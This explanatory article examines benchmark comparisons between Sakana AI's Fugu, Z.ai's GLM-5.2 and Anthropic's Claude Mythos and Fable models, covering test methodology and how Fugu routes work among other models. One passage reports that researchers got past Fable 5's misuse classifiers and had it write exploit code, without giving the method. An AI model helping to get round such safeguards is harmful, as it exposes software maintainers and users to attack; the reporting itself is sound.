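# Sakana AI's Fugu, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and the benchmarks on which they outscored Claude Mythos

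## The models, the timeline and what a benchmark score measures

Fugu, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, are AI systems that came out within ten days of each other in June 2026. Sakana AI, outside testers and many headline writers compared one or the other with Claude Mythos, a line of models from the American company Anthropic with a reputation as the best in the world at computer security. The comparisons rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. Much of the confusion about which system scored higher concerns which Claude model the testers used and how they ran the test.

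### The three companies

Sakana AI is a Tokyo startup. According to NDTV, Llion Jones and David Ha founded it in 2023. Jones co-authored the 2017 Google paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design that nearly all language models now use, and Ha had been head of research at Stability AI. Fugu is an orchestrator, a model trained to choose other models for a task and combine their work, so its scores partly reflect the models it calls.

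Z.ai is older and much larger. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in Beijing in 2019 as Zhipu AI, a name some news reports still use, and it began releasing its GLM language models in March 2021. This history comes from CAISI (2026), the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. Z.ai listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 at a valuation of $7 billion, and by mid-July its shares were worth about $65 billion. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters and run it.

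Anthropic keeps the parameters of its Claude models private and sells access to the models over the internet. It can therefore decide who uses which model and can switch a model off, as it had to do in June 2026.

### Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Reports about "Mythos" can mean any of three Anthropic releases.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first of the three models, on 7 April. *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the model could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that Anthropic did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic gave access to launch partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft and to about 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. On 2 June it said it was adding about 150 more (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Everyone else had to rely on published scores to judge the model's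 abilities.

Even the name "Mythos Preview" can refer to more than one version. Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), distinguishes an early internal checkpoint from the stronger April version that partners received. Some evaluators had tested the early version, which was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on security tasks. In Epoch AI's view, people who argued that spring that Mythos was no great advance on GPT-5.5 were not necessarily wrong, because they were talking about the early version.

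Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two forms of the same underlying model, followed on 9 June. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to all customers, with separate AI systems called classifiers screening requests for misuse. When a classifier flags a request as related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (harvesting Claude's answers to train a rival model), the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Mythos 5 runs without the cybersecurity safeguards, and at launch only Project Glasswing partners could use it. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than" Mythos Preview in most cases, at less than half the price.

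The gap between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 can be larger, though. On CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can carry out a complete simulated attack, Mythos 5 scored 36.7%, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Opus 4.8 16.6%, according to figures Epoch AI collected from Anthropic.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 should score alike on most work. Anthropic said at launch that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback to Opus 4.8, and that in those sessions the two models perform effectively the same. Security and biology are the exceptions. When Anthropic ran security tests on Fable 5 with flagged requests blocked outright, the model made no progress. A security benchmark run on the public Fable 5 may therefore measure its safeguards or the performance of Opus 4.8.

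All three are now out of date. Anthropic has since released versions 5.1 and, in November 2026, 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports much higher scores for 5.2 than for 5.1 on most of the benchmarks it covers. Since 6 October, security professionals have also been able to apply for access through one of three tiers in an expanded verification programme, which now includes the members of Project Glasswing.

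### June and July 2026

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic received a US government export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued that day. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all customers. The order did not affect Anthropic's other models, which would include Mythos Preview.

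The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic nonetheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, accepting that the classifier would also flag more harmless coding and debugging requests. The Fable 5 that returned in July hands coding tasks to Opus 4.8 more often than the early June version did, so scores from the two periods may not match exactly.

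Both rival systems came out while Fable 5 was unavailable. Z.ai gave GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding plan on 13 June, the day after the suspension, and published the weights on 16 June under the permissive MIT licence. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, gives both dates, and news reports use one or the other as the release date. Sakana AI launched Fugu on 22 June and used the suspension to market it. In *Sakana Fugu*, the company promises frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". Because of the suspension, no customer could run Fable 5 and Fugu side by side on launch day to check the comparison.

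Access returned in stages. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 was back for users worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had confirmed the change. The wider group of Glasswing partners waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still working out their access with the government.

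In the week after the weights came out, Axios's *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported that two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found GLM-5.2 on par with leading US models in their tests. According to *New Chinese Open-Weight AI Model On Par With Mythos* (Asokan, 2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on Friday 26 June that the model matched Mythos at finding bugs. By 30 June, Tech.co's *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model* (2026) had gone further, opening with the statement that China "has finally caught up with Mythos on cybersecurity". On 17 July NIST (2026), the standards institute that houses CAISI, published the government's own, more careful assessment of GLM-5.2.

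### Who made which claim

The common account, in which both companies announced over the summer that they had beaten Mythos, is imprecise for Fugu and appears to be wrong for GLM-5.2.

Sakana AI published its own comparison on launch day. It said that Fugu Ultra, the stronger of its two Fugu models, "stands shoulder-to-shoulder" with Fable 5 and Mythos Preview. That is a claim to match them overall, though Sakana AI reported higher scores for Fugu on particular tests. It took the Claude scores from Anthropic's publications and, where both Claude models had a score on the same benchmark, used the higher one. This sets Fugu a harder target, but it also means that the chart compares Fugu with Fable 5 on some rows and Mythos Preview on others. Sakana AI did not name Mythos 5 as an opponent, although an image caption in The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's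 Fable and Mythos* (2026) has Fugu beating "Fable 5 and Mythos 5". Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, so the error matters little on coding tests, but Mythos Preview's scores come from an older system.

Z.ai made more modest claims at launch. Its model card, *GLM-5.2-FP8*, compares GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and several Chinese models, but not with any Mythos or Fable model. The card's benchmarks cover reasoning, coding and tool use, but not cybersecurity. Z.ai's code repository page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, also compares the model with Opus 4.8 and places it a few points behind on one coding benchmark.

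The attribution to Z.ai seems to have crept in as the story spread. SecureWorld's *Alert* reported on 1 July that Zhipu had claimed "broader parity with Mythos". The news aggregator AInauten ran the headline *China’s Z.ai claims it can match Mythos on cybersecurity* above a summary that credits The Verge and unnamed researchers with the claim. Tech.co, for all its opening line, credits researchers too. Z.ai itself did not respond when Axios asked for comment. Its founder, Jie Tang, had said publicly that the company would likely have an open model to rival Fable before the end of the year, which is an odd forecast from someone who thinks he has already released one. (He may have had general ability in mind, and the headlines were about finding bugs.)

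Z.ai later published a comparison with Mythos for a different model, GLM-5.3, which came out on 14 August according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on the CyberGym benchmark in Z.ai's own tests. Anyone who remembers Z.ai saying that it had beaten Mythos may be thinking of this result.

### How a score arises

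Like an exam result, a benchmark score depends on the questions, the testing conditions, the time allowed and the grading, as well as on the model.

A benchmark score depends first on the tasks. Cybench, a security benchmark, has 40 tasks, and CyberGym has 1,507. Testers do not always use the full set. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, Z.ai reported its own model's score for the text-only questions, while some of the rival scores beside it cover the whole set. Epoch AI judged that about 5% of CyberGym's task descriptions were too vague to identify the right flaw, so a perfect model would score only about 95%. Once several models approach such a ceiling, the benchmark is saturated and can no longer tell them apart.

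The harness is the software around a model that gives it tasks, tools and context and collects its answers (many authors call it a scaffold). On a coding task, it controls how the model reads files, what happens when a command fails and how much of the earlier work stays in the model's context. Results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests models on command-line jobs, show how much the harness can affect scores. The table gives three published sets of scores for the same three models, two from Z.ai's model card and one from Sakana AI's launch figures, as The Decoder reprinted them.

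| Published by, and harness | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, with the Terminus-2 harness | 85 | 84 | 74 |
| Z.ai, "best reported harness" | 78.9 | 83.4 | 70.7 |
| Sakana AI, from The Decoder | 74.6 | 78.2 | 70.3 |

Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by a point in the first row and trails it by about four in the other two. Its own score varies by more than ten points across the rows. Oddly, the row that Z.ai labels "best reported" has the lower numbers for all three models. The harness may not explain the whole difference, since time limits and other settings can also differ. Z.ai allowed four hours per task when it ran GLM-5.2 with Terminus-2, but set no time limit when it ran the same benchmark through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

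Reasoning effort is another such setting. Many current models let the user choose how long the model reasons before answering, and longer reasoning usually produces better answers but costs more. GLM-5.2 has two levels, "high" and "max", and Z.ai tells anyone reproducing its benchmarks to use max. Anthropic also reports scores at each model's highest available effort unless it notes otherwise. Published scores therefore tend to reflect a model's most expensive setting, which customers may not use.

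Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. The simplest measure is pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves on a single try. Under pass@k, the model gets k tries and one success is enough. According to Epoch AI, the UK's AI Security Institute ran the April version of Mythos Preview ten times on a simulated network called Cooling Tower, and the model completed the whole attack in three of the runs. That is a 30% success rate under pass@1 but a full pass under pass@10. Both results are accurate, but a pass@1 score from one company isn't directly comparable to a pass@8 score from another.

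A score also depends on how the answers are marked. Marking is fairly reliable when a program can check the result. CyberGym, for example, counts a success only if the model's input crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the repaired one. For open-ended answers, testers often use a second language model as the judge. Z.ai used GPT-5.5 to grade its reasoning tests and Gemini 3.0 Pro to grade one of its tests of tool use. Judge models make mistakes, and two of them may mark the same answer differently.

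Whoever runs the test makes all these choices. A developer-run score is one that a company measures and publishes for its own system. It may be accurate, but the company chose the harness, the effort setting and which benchmarks to publish. Sakana AI's comparison uses its own scores for Fugu and Anthropic's scores for Claude, so both sets are developer-run and nobody tested the two under the same conditions. Z.ai's card combines developer-run scores with scores on three coding benchmarks run by outside organisations, which Z.ai credits. CAISI used Z.ai's published results in its report but also ran its own evaluations.

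Contamination is harder to see from outside. It means that a benchmark's tasks or answers were in the model's training data, so the model can recall a solution instead of working one out. Public benchmarks are the most exposed. CyberGym, for example, consists of historical vulnerabilities, and a model may well have trained on fixes that were published years ago. Some benchmarks, such as the coding test LiveCodeBench, add new problems to counter this, and others keep their tasks private. Looking up answers during the test is a separate problem and is easier to prevent. Z.ai, for example, cut off internet access for some of its coding runs.

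Even a clean, well-run test has chance in it, because its tasks are only a sample of the tasks that somebody could have written. The standard error is the typical amount by which a score would vary with another sample of similar tasks. If a model solves a share p of n tasks, and each task is simply pass or fail, then

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

A single pass-or-fail result has variance p(1 − p), and averaging n independent results divides that variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, in the same units as the score.

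If model A solves 160 of the 200 tasks on an invented benchmark, p is 0.80 and the standard error is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score, from roughly 74.5% to 85.5%. If model B solves 168 tasks, it scores 84% with a standard error of 2.6 points. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the gap between them is √(2.8² + 2.6²), or about 3.8 points, which is nearly as large as B's four-point lead. Two equally good models would score at least four points apart about three times in ten.

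Four times as many tasks would halve the standard error. When both models take the same tasks, a tester can also compare their results task by task. This usually narrows the uncertainty, because models tend to fail on the same hard tasks, but it requires the individual results as well as the totals. Averaging several runs of the whole benchmark, as Z.ai did with five runs in Claude Code, reduces the random variation from single runs but not the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, so n in the formula is still the number of tasks.

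The formula also doesn't account for harnesses, effort settings or contamination. Opus 4.8's three scores on the same benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, span ten points, and a confidence interval around any one of them would not have revealed that spread.

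## How Fugu directs other companies' models

Fugu returns one answer to each request, as any other model does, but other companies' models do most of the processing. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions that distribute this work differently. The version called Fugu passes each input to one of these models and suits everyday use, where speed matters. Fugu Ultra can split a hard problem among several of them, which takes longer.

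Fugu builds on Trinity and Fugu Ultra builds on Conductor, two research prototypes that Sakana AI published in December 2025. The prototypes' papers include controlled experiments, so they are the best evidence on whether directing other models helps.

### The worker pool

Sakana AI names three workers in the launch pool: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It describes the pool as large but doesn't list the rest. *Fugu Blends Models Task by Task*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also mentions undisclosed open models. It adds that Sakana AI has not revealed its training datasets or the size of the Fugu models.

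Fugu's pool contained no Mythos or Fable model. Sakana AI says it excluded Mythos Preview and Fable 5 because neither was publicly accessible, and the suspension had made Mythos 5 unavailable too. When Fugu outscored one of these models, it did so without using that model, though it could use Opus 4.8 from the same company. Later versions also excluded Fable 5, according to Sakana AI's *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu* and, for version 2.0, its *Sakana Fugu multi-agent system as a model*.

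Customers can exclude models from Fugu's pool, for example to meet privacy rules, but they cannot change Fugu Ultra's pool. Customers also cannot see which models handled a request, because Sakana AI treats the routing as proprietary. An outsider who runs a benchmark on Fugu therefore cannot tell which models produced the result.

Fugu's performance depends heavily on the quality of its workers. In April, when Sakana AI opened a test version to outside users, Fugu Ultra scored 54.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of repair tasks from real software projects. Opus 4.6, the Claude model of the time, scored 53.4%. By the June launch, Fugu Ultra scored 73.7% and the newer Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%. Sakana AI also improved its own methods in those two months, but much of Fugu Ultra's 19.5-point gain probably came from better workers.

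Adding a new worker model takes some training, since Fugu has to learn what the model is good at. Sakana AI expects this to take about two weeks after each major public release.

### How Fugu picks a worker

Fugu starts from an existing language model, the backbone. As a language model processes text, it turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers called a hidden state, which also carries information about the text before it. Normally the model uses the hidden state to predict the next token. Sakana AI added a much smaller component, the selection head, which uses the same hidden state to score every worker in the pool. Fugu uses the scores to choose a worker, and that worker's reply becomes the answer.

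In Trinity the head was a single linear layer, so a worker's score was a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. With d numbers in the hidden state and L workers in the pool, the head needs only L × d weights.

Fugu can choose a worker by reading a hidden state in its backbone near the start, then pass on the request immediately. This adds little delay because the backbone doesn't have to generate text, which models do slowly, one token at a time.

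Sakana AI also left nearly all of the backbone unchanged. It used singular value decomposition to split a few of the backbone's weight matrices into three parts each, W = UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold directions and Σ holds a scaling factor for each direction. Training changed only the scaling factors. That left very few numbers to adjust, which matters for the second stage of training.

Fugu picks one worker per input, but in a coding task it can pick a different one each time the harness asks for the next step. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the set of command-line jobs, Sakana AI found that Fugu alternated between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. In one task, GPT-5.5 fetched two versions of a program and began to merge them. When the merge produced a conflict, Fugu switched to Opus 4.8, which rechecked the setup, found that neither version contained the rule the program needed, and worked out the rule itself.

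### How Sakana AI trained Fugu

The first stage of training used single questions with known answers, in subjects such as coding and mathematics. Every worker answered each question several times, and Sakana AI averaged each worker's rewards. It then turned the averages into target probabilities with a softmax function:

target for worker j = exp(rⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(rₖ / τ)

Here rⱼ is worker j's average reward, the sum runs over all the workers, and τ is a setting called the temperature. Suppose three workers average 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 on a question, and the temperature is 0.2.

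| Worker | Average reward | Reward ÷ 0.2 | Exponential | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 4 | 54.6 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.6 | 3 | 20.1 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.04 |

Dividing each exponential by their total, 77.4, gives the last column, which sums to 1.01 because of rounding. A lower temperature favours the best worker more strongly. At 0.05, worker A's target would be 0.98, while at 1.0 the three targets would be 0.42, 0.35 and 0.23. *How Fugu Is Implemented*, an independent technical blog post, points out that Sakana AI has not disclosed the temperature it used.

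The softmax keeps the size of the differences between workers. Labeling only the best worker would treat worker B, which usually succeeds, the same as worker C, which usually fails. And when two workers are nearly equal, a few lucky answers would decide which one got the label.

Training then adjusts the head and the scaling factors to move Fugu's probabilities towards the targets. Sakana AI measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ / πⱼ), where p is the target probability and π is Fugu's current one. The divergence is zero when the two agree, and would be about 0.38 if Fugu gave each of the three workers above an equal chance.

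Sakana AI found that some models planned well but were less reliable at editing files or using tools, while others with lower reasoning scores did better in a coding harness. For the second stage, it therefore built complete tasks from sessions in the coding tools Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. Fugu got a reward of 1 if the whole task succeeded and 0 if it failed.

Such a reward is hard to learn from. A failed task may have involved dozens of choices, and a single 0 at the end doesn't show which one was wrong. Sakana AI used an evolutionary search called sep-CMA-ES, short for separable covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, which needs only the final results. Each round has four steps:

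1. Take the current values of all the trainable numbers, θ.
2. Make a set of variants by adding random noise: θ + σDz. Here z is a list of random draws from a normal distribution, σ sets the overall size of the changes and D scales the change to each number separately.
3. Run every variant on whole tasks, several times over, and record its average reward.
4. Average the best variants, giving the better ones more weight. The result is the new θ.

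"Separable" refers to D. The full method also tracks how every pair of numbers should vary together, which would require a matrix with about 379 million entries for Trinity's 19,456 trainable numbers. The separable version keeps only one scale per number. *How Fugu Is Implemented* found that these scales barely changed during Trinity's 60 rounds, so the search behaved almost like a simpler one with a single step size.

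### What Trinity had shown

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of selection on a small scale in *TRINITY*, using a backbone with 0.6 billion parameters. The pool had seven entries: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and four from smaller open models, with one model counted twice because it ran in two modes.

Trinity also gave the chosen model a role. A "Thinker" planned or criticised, a "Worker" did the task, and a "Verifier" accepted the answer or sent it back. The process ended when a Verifier accepted the answer or the turns ran out, normally after five. Sakana AI dropped the roles from Fugu to make it faster.

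Xu and colleagues reported that Trinity scored 86.2% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Working alone, GPT-5 scored 83.8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 67.2% and Claude Sonnet 4 46.5%. The test had 175 questions, so Trinity's lead over GPT-5 comes to about four of them. The standard error for a score of 86.2% on 175 questions is about 2.6 points, slightly more than the lead. The paper gives ±0.5, which is too small to include uncertainty from the choice of questions. With at most two turns, Trinity scored 82.3%, below GPT-5 alone, and with six it scored 86.3%.

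To check whether Trinity was better only because it had more attempts, Xu and colleagues ran a separate set of tests that limited each answer to 4,096 tokens. They gave the single models five times that limit, or five rounds to revise their own answers. Trinity still outperformed them on the four benchmarks whose question types it had trained on. Its error rate was on average 21.9% lower than that of the second-best method.

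In another experiment, Xu and colleagues tested the effect of model choice by keeping the roles but sending every request to the same model. With GPT-5 in every role, the average over the four benchmarks was 66.0%, against 70.4% for the full system, so choosing among models added 4.4 points on average. It did not help on every benchmark. On RLPR, a set of general reasoning questions, Gemini alone scored 43.0%, higher than Trinity's 40.7%.

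Trinity's gains were smaller on benchmarks it had not trained for. Xu and colleagues tested it on four of these, and it matched or exceeded every worker on all of them. On a mathematics competition with 30 questions, it scored 50.0% against 46.7% for the best worker, a difference of one question. It tied with Claude Sonnet 4 on a coding benchmark.

The paper's results also support using evolutionary search. Trinity scored 88.0% on a mathematics benchmark when trained with sep-CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, 78.6% with supervised training, and 45.9% with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method. On LiveCodeBench, in runs with the short answer limit, the first two were much closer, with sep-CMA-ES at 61.5% and supervised training at 59.2%. Fugu's two-stage training combines these two methods, which did best on the coding test.

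Outsiders can check part of this because Sakana AI released Trinity's trained parameters. *How Fugu Is Implemented* reports running them on 37 test cases and getting the expected model and role in 35. The test confirms how the selection works but did not rerun the benchmarks. The post also says the commercial Fugu has a 0.6-billion-parameter backbone, but Sakana AI has not disclosed the size, and the figure seems to come from the Trinity paper.

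The released training log also records a small bonus for spreading work across different models. Some of the variety in Trinity's choices may therefore come from this bonus, whether or not variety improved the answers.

### How Fugu Ultra plans a workflow

Fugu Ultra does generate text, in the form of a plan with up to five steps. Each step has a subtask in ordinary language, an assigned worker and a list of the earlier outputs that worker may see. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) gives a short example from the prototype. Conductor wrote a two-step plan for counting the stretches of a list that contain every distinct value in the list.

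| Step | Worker | Subtask | Earlier outputs it may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model 2 | Develop an efficient algorithm | None |
| 2 | Model 0 | Write the algorithm in Python | All |

The access lists determine the shape of the workflow, which is a chain if each worker sees the previous output, or a small tree if two workers see no earlier output and a third sees both their answers. Sakana AI describes a tree that Fugu Ultra built for a Humanity's Last Exam question about the computer game Heroes of Might and Magic III. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 tried the question independently, but Gemini got a defence statistic wrong and GPT misapplied a rule. A second instance of Gemini saw both attempts and combined their correct parts into the right answer.

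In a tree like this, the worker that combines the answers matters most. Some earlier multi-model systems always use the same model for this, and Sakana AI argues that they struggle wherever that model is weak. Fugu Ultra can choose a different model for each question. It chose Gemini for the game question, which depended on obscure facts, and GPT-5.5 for a question in advanced geometry.

Some requests need fewer than five steps. Vercel, which resells access to the model, says on its *Fugu Ultra* product page that the model uses between one and three agents, depending on the problem. Sakana AI says Fugu can also choose itself as a worker, which lets it plan a second round after seeing the results of the first.

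### How Sakana AI trained Fugu Ultra

There was no set of correct workflows to train on, so Sakana AI used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different approaches and training makes the successful ones more likely. Fugu Ultra writes a workflow, the workers carry it out, and the system compares the final output with the known solution. The reward is 0 if the software cannot read the workflow, 0.5 if it can but the answer is wrong, and 1 if the answer is right. The 0.5 rewards the model for getting the format right even before it can solve the problem.

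The algorithm is GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation. Fugu Ultra writes a group of workflows for the same question, and GRPO compares each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the four workflows in a group receive rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the first workflow more likely and the last one less likely. If all four had received the same reward, the question would have had no effect on training, because no workflow would have been better than average. GRPO also limits how much a single update can change the model. Many versions add a penalty for drifting from the original model, but Sakana AI left this out.

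The reward does not favour any particular way of dividing the work. Sakana AI reports that Fugu Ultra learned on its own to break problems down and match the parts to different workers. The training data mixed public datasets with tasks that experts designed to resemble real use.

### Isolation and shared memory

Many tasks require the workers to take actions, such as opening a file or running a command. The worker requests the action, and the user's computer sends back the result. With a single model, the system only has to add the result to the conversation. In Fugu Ultra, any worker can make a request at any time, so the system has to record which worker made it and that worker's place in the plan.

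Fugu also has to decide what the other workers may see. Within a workflow, each worker sees only its own actions and any actions by other workers that the access list allows. Without this separation, the first worker to handle the files tended to set the direction for the rest, and later workers added little. Sakana AI calls this "orchestration collapse".

A repair task from SWE-Bench Pro shows why a fresh start can help. Teleport, an access-management system, returned an error when a user added another device for one-time passwords. Opus 4.8 traced the error through the server's code but didn't find the cause. Fugu Ultra then had GPT-5.5 examine the problem afresh. GPT-5.5 found that the fault was in the user's program, where two processes were interfering with each other, and that the server error was only a symptom. Opus used this finding to write the repair.

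When Fugu Ultra starts a new workflow, its workers can see the tool calls from earlier workflows, but they still work separately on the current problem. Without that history, they would keep opening the same files and repeating the same commands in a long conversation.

### What Conductor had shown

Conductor had 7 billion parameters, far more than Trinity, and used the same seven workers. Nielsen and colleagues trained it on 960 problems in 200 rounds of GRPO. They then compared its scores with the highest they could find for each worker, from their own tests and public leaderboards.

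| Benchmark | What it tests | Best single worker | Conductor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Competition mathematics | 99.0 (GPT-5) | 99.4 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 93.5 (GPT-5) | 94.1 |
| RLPR | General reasoning | 42.2 (GPT-5) | 44.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 82.9 (GPT-5) | 83.9 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 90.8 (GPT-5) | 93.3 |
| BigCodeBench | Practical programming | 37.5 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 37.9 |
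| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 84.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 87.5 |

Conductor averaged 77.3, against 74.8 for GPT-5, the best worker overall. Picking the best worker for each benchmark would have given an average of 75.8. Knowing which model suits which subject could therefore account for about 1 point of Conductor's 2.5-point lead. The other 1.5 points came from something else, such as better instructions or combined answers.

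Conductor's lead was much larger when the workers' reasoning was more tightly limited. In a second comparison under those limits, it beat the best worker on AIME 2025 by 20 points, 66.7% to 46.7%, compared with 2.5 points when the workers could reason at full length. Part of a workflow's benefit may therefore come from extra reasoning, which a single model can also do if it has the time. This matters for Fugu because Sakana AI compares it with workers at their maximum reasoning effort.

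Still, there is evidence that the written instructions help. Nielsen and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter Conductor, which learned to choose the same workers in the same proportions as the larger one. The larger Conductor scored higher on LiveCodeBench, which the researchers attributed to better-written subtasks.

Conductor also learned to use more steps on harder problems, although its training didn't reward saving effort. It typically used about two steps for MMLU questions and three or four for LiveCodeBench, and averaged about three overall. Letting it call itself raised its BigCodeBench score from 37.8% to 40.0% but made no difference on AIME 2025.

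The pool of models could also change. After Nielsen and colleagues trained Conductor further with random selections of workers, it outscored Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10% using only the open models, under the tighter limits. This gives some support to Sakana AI's argument that Fugu could keep working if one supplier cut it off.

### Who does what in practice

Fugu and Fugu Ultra both learned to favour certain models for certain tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 they sent most of the work to GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three named workers on that benchmark, and on GPQA Diamond they relied mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Fugu Ultra divided Humanity's Last Exam quite evenly overall, but Sakana AI found that it sent most of the mathematics to GPT-5.5 and most of the chemistry and biology to Gemini.

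The clearest example of workers correcting each other comes from Terminal-Bench 2.1. The task was to set up a server from which other computers could install a small Python package called vectorops. Fugu Ultra gave the job to GPT-5.5, which built the server, checked that it could connect and reported success.

Fugu Ultra then prompted Opus 4.8 to list every concrete risk in GPT's work. Opus found three: GPT had used a basic file server where the job called for package-server software, had assembled the package by hand in a way that could easily break, and had not set up the operating system properly, so several commands would fail. While looking into these, Opus also found that GPT's check was mistaken, because the reply had come from an old server process that was still running. Fugu Ultra passed the findings back to GPT, which fixed the build and completed the task.

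GPT-5.5 had already tested its own work, so without a second worker it might well have submitted the faulty server. But Sakana AI chose this example from its successes, and it doesn't report how often a second worker catches a real fault or how often one wrongly changes correct work.

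## Fugu Ultra's launch scores against Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Sakana AI's launch-day chart compares Fugu with Anthropic's models on eight benchmarks. Sakana AI tested Fugu and Fugu Ultra itself but didn't test Mythos Preview or Fable 5, so every Claude score in the chart comes from someone else's test.

The table below sets Fugu Ultra's scores beside the Claude scores. The Claude figures for GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench come from Sakana AI's chart, as NDTV reported them. The other exact figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report published with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. All scores are percentages, and the last column compares Fugu Ultra with the higher Claude score.

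| Benchmark | What it asks | Fugu Ultra | Fable 5 | Mythos Preview | Fugu Ultra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in science | 95.5 | – | 94.6 | +0.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,055 competitive programming problems | 93.2 | 89.8 | – | +3.4 |
| CharXiv Reasoning | Questions about charts in scientific papers | 86.6 | – | 86.2 | +0.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 jobs on a computer's command line | 82.1 | 84.3 | – | −2.2 |
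| SWE-Bench Pro | Repairs to real software projects | 73.7 | 80.0 | 77.8 | −6.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 very hard academic questions, without tools | 50.0 | – | 56.8 | −6.8 |
| SciCode | Programs that solve research problems in science | 58.7 | above 60.1 | – | behind |
| CTI-REALM | Rules for detecting attacks, written from reports on attackers | – | – | – | ahead |

For the last two rows, *Fugu Blends Models Task by Task* ranks the models but doesn't give the Claude models' scores. On SciCode, Fable 5 finished just ahead of the basic Fugu, which scored 60.1%. On CTI-REALM, Fugu Ultra finished ahead of both Claude models. Sakana AI left CTI-REALM out of its table of exact scores, so the result appears only in the chart.

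By these figures, Fugu Ultra leads on four benchmarks and trails on four. Sakana AI's own chart seems to show it leading on five, because the chart uses a different Claude score for Terminal-Bench.

### Where the Claude scores came from

The chart's caption attributes every score except Fugu's to the model's developer. In an appendix to the technical report, however, Sakana AI says it used Anthropic's figures "wherever possible" and otherwise relied on public leaderboards and testing services such as Artificial Analysis and Vals AI.

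LiveCodeBench is probably one of the exceptions. Anthropic's system card has no section on it, and Sakana AI took the LiveCodeBench scores for Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Vals AI. Fable 5's 89.8% most likely also came from Vals AI.

Anthropic had published a Terminal-Bench 2.1 score of 84.3% for Fable 5, higher than Fugu Ultra's 82.1%. Yet *Fugu Blends Models Task by Task* lists both Fugu models as ahead of Fable 5, even though the basic Fugu scored only 80.2%. If the article reports the chart correctly, Sakana AI must have used a score for Fable 5 below 80.2%. A difference in harnesses could reasonably explain this. Sakana AI ran Fugu in the Terminus 2 harness and looked for rival scores from that harness, whereas Anthropic had switched to mini-SWE-agent because Terminus 2 caused more timeouts.

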